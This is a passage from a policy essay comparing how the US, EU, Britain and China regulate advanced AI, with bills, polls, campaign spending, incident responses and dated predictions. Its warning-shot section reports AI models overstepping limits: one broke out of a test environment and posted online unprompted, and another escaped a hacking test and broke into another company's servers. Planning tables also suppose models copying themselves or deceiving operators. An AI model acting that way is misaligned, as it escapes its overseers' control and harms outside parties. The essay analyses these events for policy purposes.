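Three proposals now go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

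| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, applied before internal use as well as release |
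| Distinctive feature | Least prescriptive | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would require tests before a company used a model internally as well as before release, which matters because some of the feared accidents could happen before release. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

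Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. However, a regulator needs time to hire staff and write tests, and the emergency powers would cover some of the wait.

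Support has also narrowed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". His version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

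State law matters more while Congress debates. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The law has influence far outside the state because most leading American companies are based in California or do business there. According to CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state rules on the most powerful models.

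### The European Union's binding duties

The EU has gone furthest in regulating advanced AI by law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An AFP report in Aletihad (2026) contrasted these binding rules with the voluntary American approach.

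The European Commission's power to fine these providers under the Act began on 2 August 2026, after their duties had taken effect. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €100 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, which is a stronger reason to comply than anything in the White House accord. Four months after the power began, it is too early to judge whether the Commission will use it.

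In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code explaining how companies could meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control among the risks that providers should assess. Meta refused to sign it but still has to obey the Act. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the code as "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

Governments weakened the Act before they passed it. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied for lighter requirements on the models that underlie many AI products, because they worried about competitiveness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it did not propose the same delay for the main duties on powerful general-purpose models.

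### Britain's institute and its missing law

Britain created the first government body for testing the most advanced models. It announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with £100 million over two years, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up a similar institute at about the same time and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in 2024.

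The institute counts as action rather than acknowledgement because it has staff, money and results. But it depends on companies agreeing to give it access, and it can't stop them from releasing a model that does badly in a test. The government promised in July 2024 to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Chatham House writes that the government has focused instead on attracting American investment and moving closer to American business rules.

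Chatham House also reports that the institute's original £100 million budget was less than major AI companies spend in a week, and that the EU provided €1 billion to enforce and implement its Act. Industry analysts expected the largest data-centre companies to spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026.

The comparison somewhat overstates the shortage, since testing a model costs far less than building it. The number of qualified testers and the access they have are probably better measures of whether an institute can do its job. Chatham House thinks most regulators fall short on these too, because they lack the technical staff and computing power to examine the leading models independently and must rely on what developers report or agree to show them.

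### Chinese controls and the talks with Washington

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must register them with the authorities, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules mainly address the content these services produce for users. A revised cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 also calls for monitoring AI risks, but in general terms.

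These rules give the government considerable power over companies and could serve as a basis for controls on more dangerous abilities. But neither the 2023 rules nor the revised law sets a public limit on an AI system's ability to copy itself or evade control, which the standards committee described in 2024.

China and the United States have also begun to discuss AI more regularly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026 the American side announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In an emergency, a working channel would let either government ask whether a cyberattack was deliberate or came from a system that had escaped its operators.

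Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

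The dialogue and the incident channel may become real preparations, but the November agreement is so far only a spoken acknowledgement. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on the models it builds or a way for the other to check them.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

The tests and audits described so far are mostly meant to prevent accidents. A government also needs a plan in case prevention fails, including who can order a company to disconnect a system, who warns hospitals, and how agencies would work if the system had spread to other countries.

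In June 2024, CISA brought government officials and companies together for the first US federal exercise on a security incident involving AI. The June 2026 order added a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and companies are to find and repair software weaknesses. Both help against AI-assisted hacking, but no public federal plan appears to set out what agencies would do if a developer lost control of a model. The order that took Anthropic's models offline was not such a plan.

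The EU requires companies to report serious incidents, which would help officials learn of a problem but does not specify who should respond. China's general national emergency plan requires officials to handle AI emergencies, but this does not show that local officials have trained for them. Britain does not appear to have published an emergency plan specific to AI by the end of 2025. Governments may have classified plans, and general arrangements for cyberattacks or power failures would help in some AI emergencies.

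### Why governments hold back

American officials have said openly why they are reluctant to regulate AI. The June order says the country will not "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN reported.

Competition with China is the other main American reason. In May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the June order because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Newsday. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all developers slowed down, but a developer that slows down alone loses ground.

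Other governments also have reasons not to act. Chatham House attributes the EU's softer line to industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and worry about weak growth. Countries without leading AI companies want access to American or Chinese technology and hesitate to offend the suppliers. Chatham House also believes that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home.

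Competition is a serious argument against a long compulsory pause in one country, but a weaker one against measures that hardly slow development, such as publishing the rules for model reviews, reporting incidents or deciding who takes charge in an emergency. Some security measures may even help a country compete by protecting its companies' models from foreign theft.

Uncertainty is a similar reason for restraint. If experts can't agree on how likely loss of control is, an expensive or rigid rule could do more harm than good, and a technology that changes within months can make a detailed law obsolete. But uncertainty is also a reason to pay for better tests, as Britain has done, and to require companies to share results, as the EU has done. The American task force has asked for a report on model control, due before most of the measures in any of the three bills could take effect.

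## What the record predicts for government action on AI

Five obstacles recurred in the earlier cases, though no single case had all five. Voters did not reward prevention, an industry stood to lose from it, warnings came without a date, several bodies shared the work, and planners prepared for the wrong version of the danger. Checking which of these obstacles apply to AI gives some idea of what governments will do next.

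### Public worry and what people vote on

Voters in the American county data ignored spending on preparedness, perhaps because few had heard of it. Most Americans have heard of AI, and many want it to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

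Answers like these depend on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% chose it, but 52% were still more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would slow AI's development but not stop it.

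Public worry about AI puts pressure on politicians only if it changes votes. In the November 2026 midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). More than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their choice, though not the most important one (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). In NBC's exit polls, voters ranked the economy first (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

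People can see the data centre they live next to, but hardly anyone will ever see an audit of how a model behaves. A politician can therefore win votes by blocking a data centre but not by making a catastrophe less likely. Healy and Malhotra found a similar pattern for disasters.

Neither party has an obvious advantage on AI. In the poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The issue may also be turning partisan. Since 2023, the share of liberals who worry that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). If that continues, a bill that needs votes from both parties will be harder to pass.

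### An industry on both sides

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the same elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

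Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced the money through election filings. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of regulation.

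The networks then became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results understate the influence of campaign spending. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend more than $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor a bill, and nobody could count that decision. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) similarly argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of its money, though she thinks the 2026 losses have weakened that fear.

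So far neither network has what it wants. Leading the Future wants Congress to override stronger state laws, but none of the three main bills would do that. Congress has also not passed the safeguards that Public First favours. Delay in Congress suits companies that want few rules, although it leaves the state laws in force.

The split among AI companies still makes AI easier to regulate than subprime mortgages were. DuPont dropped its opposition to limits on CFCs once it expected rules and saw a profit in substitutes. Anthropic might also profit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, or it may believe the danger is real. In either case, a senator who supports regulation can cite a leading developer. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its president funds the campaign for light regulation, but in July the company joined Anthropic in supporting a call for governments to create a coordinated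 way to slow risky jumps in capability, according to Axios.

### Warnings, owners and scenarios

Warnings about AI are even less definite than warnings about pandemics. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Axios). Many experts would give a much lower figure. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or 4% over a four-year term (1 − 0.9^0.4). A president who accepted that figure would still have a 96% chance of leaving office before any such disaster.

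One advantage with AI is that researchers can test a new model before its release, while nobody can test the next influenza virus before it exists. A test might show that a specific company's model can break into a hospital's network. That would be closer to a tactical warning than anything American officials had about aviation in the summer of 2001, but it would help only if somebody had the authority to act on it.

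Authority is divided among several bodies in the United States and unclear in Britain. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office led a review of 23 emergency response capabilities in 2026, but that no British body has the job of working out what an AI emergency would require. In Oslo, confusion over who was responsible delayed the government by years. Officials might have only hours to respond if an AI model copied itself to rented computers in another country.

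Governments also risk planning for a single scenario again. The American reviews cover only models that are good at hacking, and that focus will probably strengthen because most of the serious incidents so far have involved hacking. Britain's register has no worst-case scenario for a sudden AI emergency.

### Differences from the earlier cases

AI is harder to govern than most earlier dangers because it changes faster. Britain kept its influenza strategy for almost 15 years, and the virus would have behaved much the same at the end of that period as at the start. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. By July 2026 the security company Sysdig had described what appeared to be the first ransomware attacker to automate the whole process. The attacks were of different kinds, so comparing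 them gives only a rough measure of progress. But the reports came eight months apart, while most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

Unlike influenza, AI is also something governments want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, but not necessarily to make it safer. In one of their scenarios, the American government runs a national project to build advanced AI before its rivals. They rate the risk of losing control of AI in that scenario as high, so a larger role for the state is not evidence that it is acting on the danger.

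AI has not caused a disaster that officials could learn from. South Korea rebuilt its disease control after MERS, and British planners could at least use the 1918 influenza pandemic to estimate how many people a future one might kill.

Some differences make action on AI easier. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a regulator can contact all of them quickly. The Federal Reserve would have had to reach a large and changing group of mortgage lenders, many of which no regulator examined. The American government has also shown that it can get a model taken offline almost immediately.

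### Whether an incident would bring action

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to show a danger but short of a catastrophe. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that many researchers think stricter and costlier measures will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses.

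Others doubt that governments would make good use of a warning shot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, write in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, that it is hard to say whether such events will happen and that the world is not prepared to take full advantage of them. An incident could also lead to the wrong measures. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a government might buy more AI to defend its networks and leave developers alone. If AI helped someone create a virus, investigators might never discover AI's role.

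A third group thinks the known risks do not justify much more regulation. Trump and his adviser David Sacks belong to it, since both have treated heavy regulation as a greater threat to the country than AI models.

Several incidents have already tested these views. Most of the details below come from *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay.

| Incident | What happened | Official response |
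|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers, reported November 2025 | Automated most of several operations with Anthropic's Claude Code | A congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | Little in Washington |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Broke out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so | Little to the escape; the model's hacking ability helped to change the administration's position |
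| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Apparently the first fully automated ransomware attacker | Little |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unreleased model escaped during a hacking test and broke into another company's servers | Letters from leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general; a voluntary accord two months later |

Those who expect incidents to be ignored were right about most of these. The Mexican case is the most striking, because the stolen files included records of domestic violence victims and the attacker took control of the systems that run one state's IT. The Hugging Face case is evidence against that expectation. The two letters went out on 3 August, within about two weeks of the disclosure, and the attorneys general, all Republicans, told OpenAI to preserve its data. OpenAI also rewrote its safety rules, according to Axios.

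*What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes the difference largely to presentation. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's incidents themselves and stressed their importance, while Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document. That is plausible, but the escape at OpenAI was more serious than the similar ones at Anthropic, because OpenAI's model had found a previously unknown software flaw. Attention may also have built up over nine months until one more incident was enough. Five cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

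The response addressed only part of the danger. OpenAI was still testing the model internally when it attacked Hugging Face, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, told Common Dreams that the government needs to see what companies are building and cannot rely on tests just before commercial release. The monitoring promised in the September accord would come closer to providing that visibility, but it is not legally binding.

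Sceptics can also point out that nobody is known to have died, that the hackers mostly did what hackers already do, only faster, and that the companies corrected the faults. This argument is fair for the Chinese and Mexican cases, in which people chose the targets. It is less convincing for Hugging Face, because nobody had told the model to attack that company. But breaking rules to finish a test is still far from trying to take power, and the incident cannot show how likely a model is to try that.

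Nuclear accidents suggest that how much governments do after an incident depends on what was in place beforehand. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across Europe, governments adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant and led to American reforms but no treaty. AI incidents so far are more like Three Mile Island, and no international body for AI has standing comparable to the Agency's.

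### Planning without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to prepare for AI emergencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Officials would ask what the government needs to be able to do in many different emergencies, rather than rank the dangers. This approach addresses the mistake that British officials made with influenza.

The planners begin with four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biology and AI-assisted hacking. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the planners look for a severe scenario to fit each combination. This forces them to include cases they might not have thought of. When American officials drew up national planning scenarios without such a rule, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism.

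Next they list capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model already in use. For every scenario, raters judge whether each capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effect from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis), and its harm from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe and lasting).

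A government then picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability scores at least 2 for effect and at most 2 for harm. A stricter "decisive" rule requires a 3 for effect. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Bringing agencies together (effect, harm) | Cutting off the model (effect, harm) |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to rented computers | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
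| A group releases a virus it designed with AI | 2, 1 | Not applicable |
| Hackers attack a power grid with a model that hospitals also use | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A model deceives its operators inside a company | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Passes the no-regret rule** | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** |
| **Passes the decisive rule** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

Bringing agencies together helps in any crisis but does not resolve it. Cutting off the model can end a crisis, though it is rarely suitable. The pilot had a similar result. Under the decisive rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployed systems passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Under most other rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. If this result holds, governments could start coordinating before they agree about the risk.

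The pilot also suggests that improvisation would work worst against loss of control, the least familiar danger. Raters judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation, and the gap between preparing and improvising was wider for loss of control than for hacking or biology. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 might still fail.

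These results are tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. A full assessment would rate each capability in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. Raters can only guess how well a government would do something no government has done. Even if every scenario has equal weight, the results still depend on the judgement of whoever picks the scenarios.

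The method produces a list but does not specify when to act or who should pay. British officials also had a list, of 22 lessons, after Exercise Cygnus.

### Commitments made in advance

In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides beforehand to take a certain step if tests show that an AI system has a certain ability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted versions of this. If Norwegian ministers had decided in 2004 that guards would put up temporary barriers unless the permanent ones were ready within a year, the street might have been closed by 2006.

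Companies' voluntary commitments are weak under competition. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers set different thresholds, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model crosses one, and that since February 2026 Anthropic has made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures it can verify. A government could impose one threshold on all developers and check whether their models cross it. It would still have to choose that threshold, and Mengesha and colleagues also cite experiments in which players stopped contributing toward preventing a shared disaster when they did not know where the danger began. With an agreed threshold, everyone would know when to act, but it may be above or below the point where the danger actually begins.

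One remedy for shared ownership of a risk is to agree in advance on who will coordinate the response. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, which would cost very little. Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans for the same set of scenarios. Officials could discover, for example, that two companies each expect the other to shut down a rented server. Filers could be required to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions set in their own plan were met.

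Without the bond and regular drills, such a registry could fill with fantasy documents like Alyeska's oil spill plan. The registry also has to overcome the problem it is meant to solve, because each company would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, including the ability to monitor the computing power it requires, before there is political will for a halt. They argue that even people who oppose a halt should want the option. But rivals might not believe that a government building such a system would leave it unused, and Chinese reluctance to accept inspections would be a serious obstacle.

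### Five predictions

If AI follows the earlier cases, the following should hold until 31 December 2027.

1. Congress will not require federal approval before companies release their most powerful models. Neither party gains much from the issue, and companies that want few rules need only delay. The prediction is wrong if the president signs such a law by that date.

2. All six companies in the White House accord will announce by its deadline of 31 December 2026 that they have engaged an auditor, but no more than two will publish an auditor's report in 2027 that identifies a standard they failed to meet. Hiring an auditor is visible and easy, while publishing a failure invites blame. One missing announcement or three such reports would refute this.

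3. More American states will pass laws in 2027 that restrict the building of data centres than laws that require outside tests of advanced models, because voters notice buildings. An equal or higher number of testing laws would refute this.

4. Neither the American nor the British government will publish both a plan that names who takes charge when a developer loses control of a model and the findings of an exercise that tested it. Either government can refute this by publishing the two documents.

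5. If an AI system outside its developer's control cuts off power, water or hospital care for at least 100,000 people in the United States, the administration will restrict at least one named model within 30 days, using powers it already has. The order of June 2026 shows that it can. Thirty days without a restriction would refute the prediction, which remains untested if no such incident happens.
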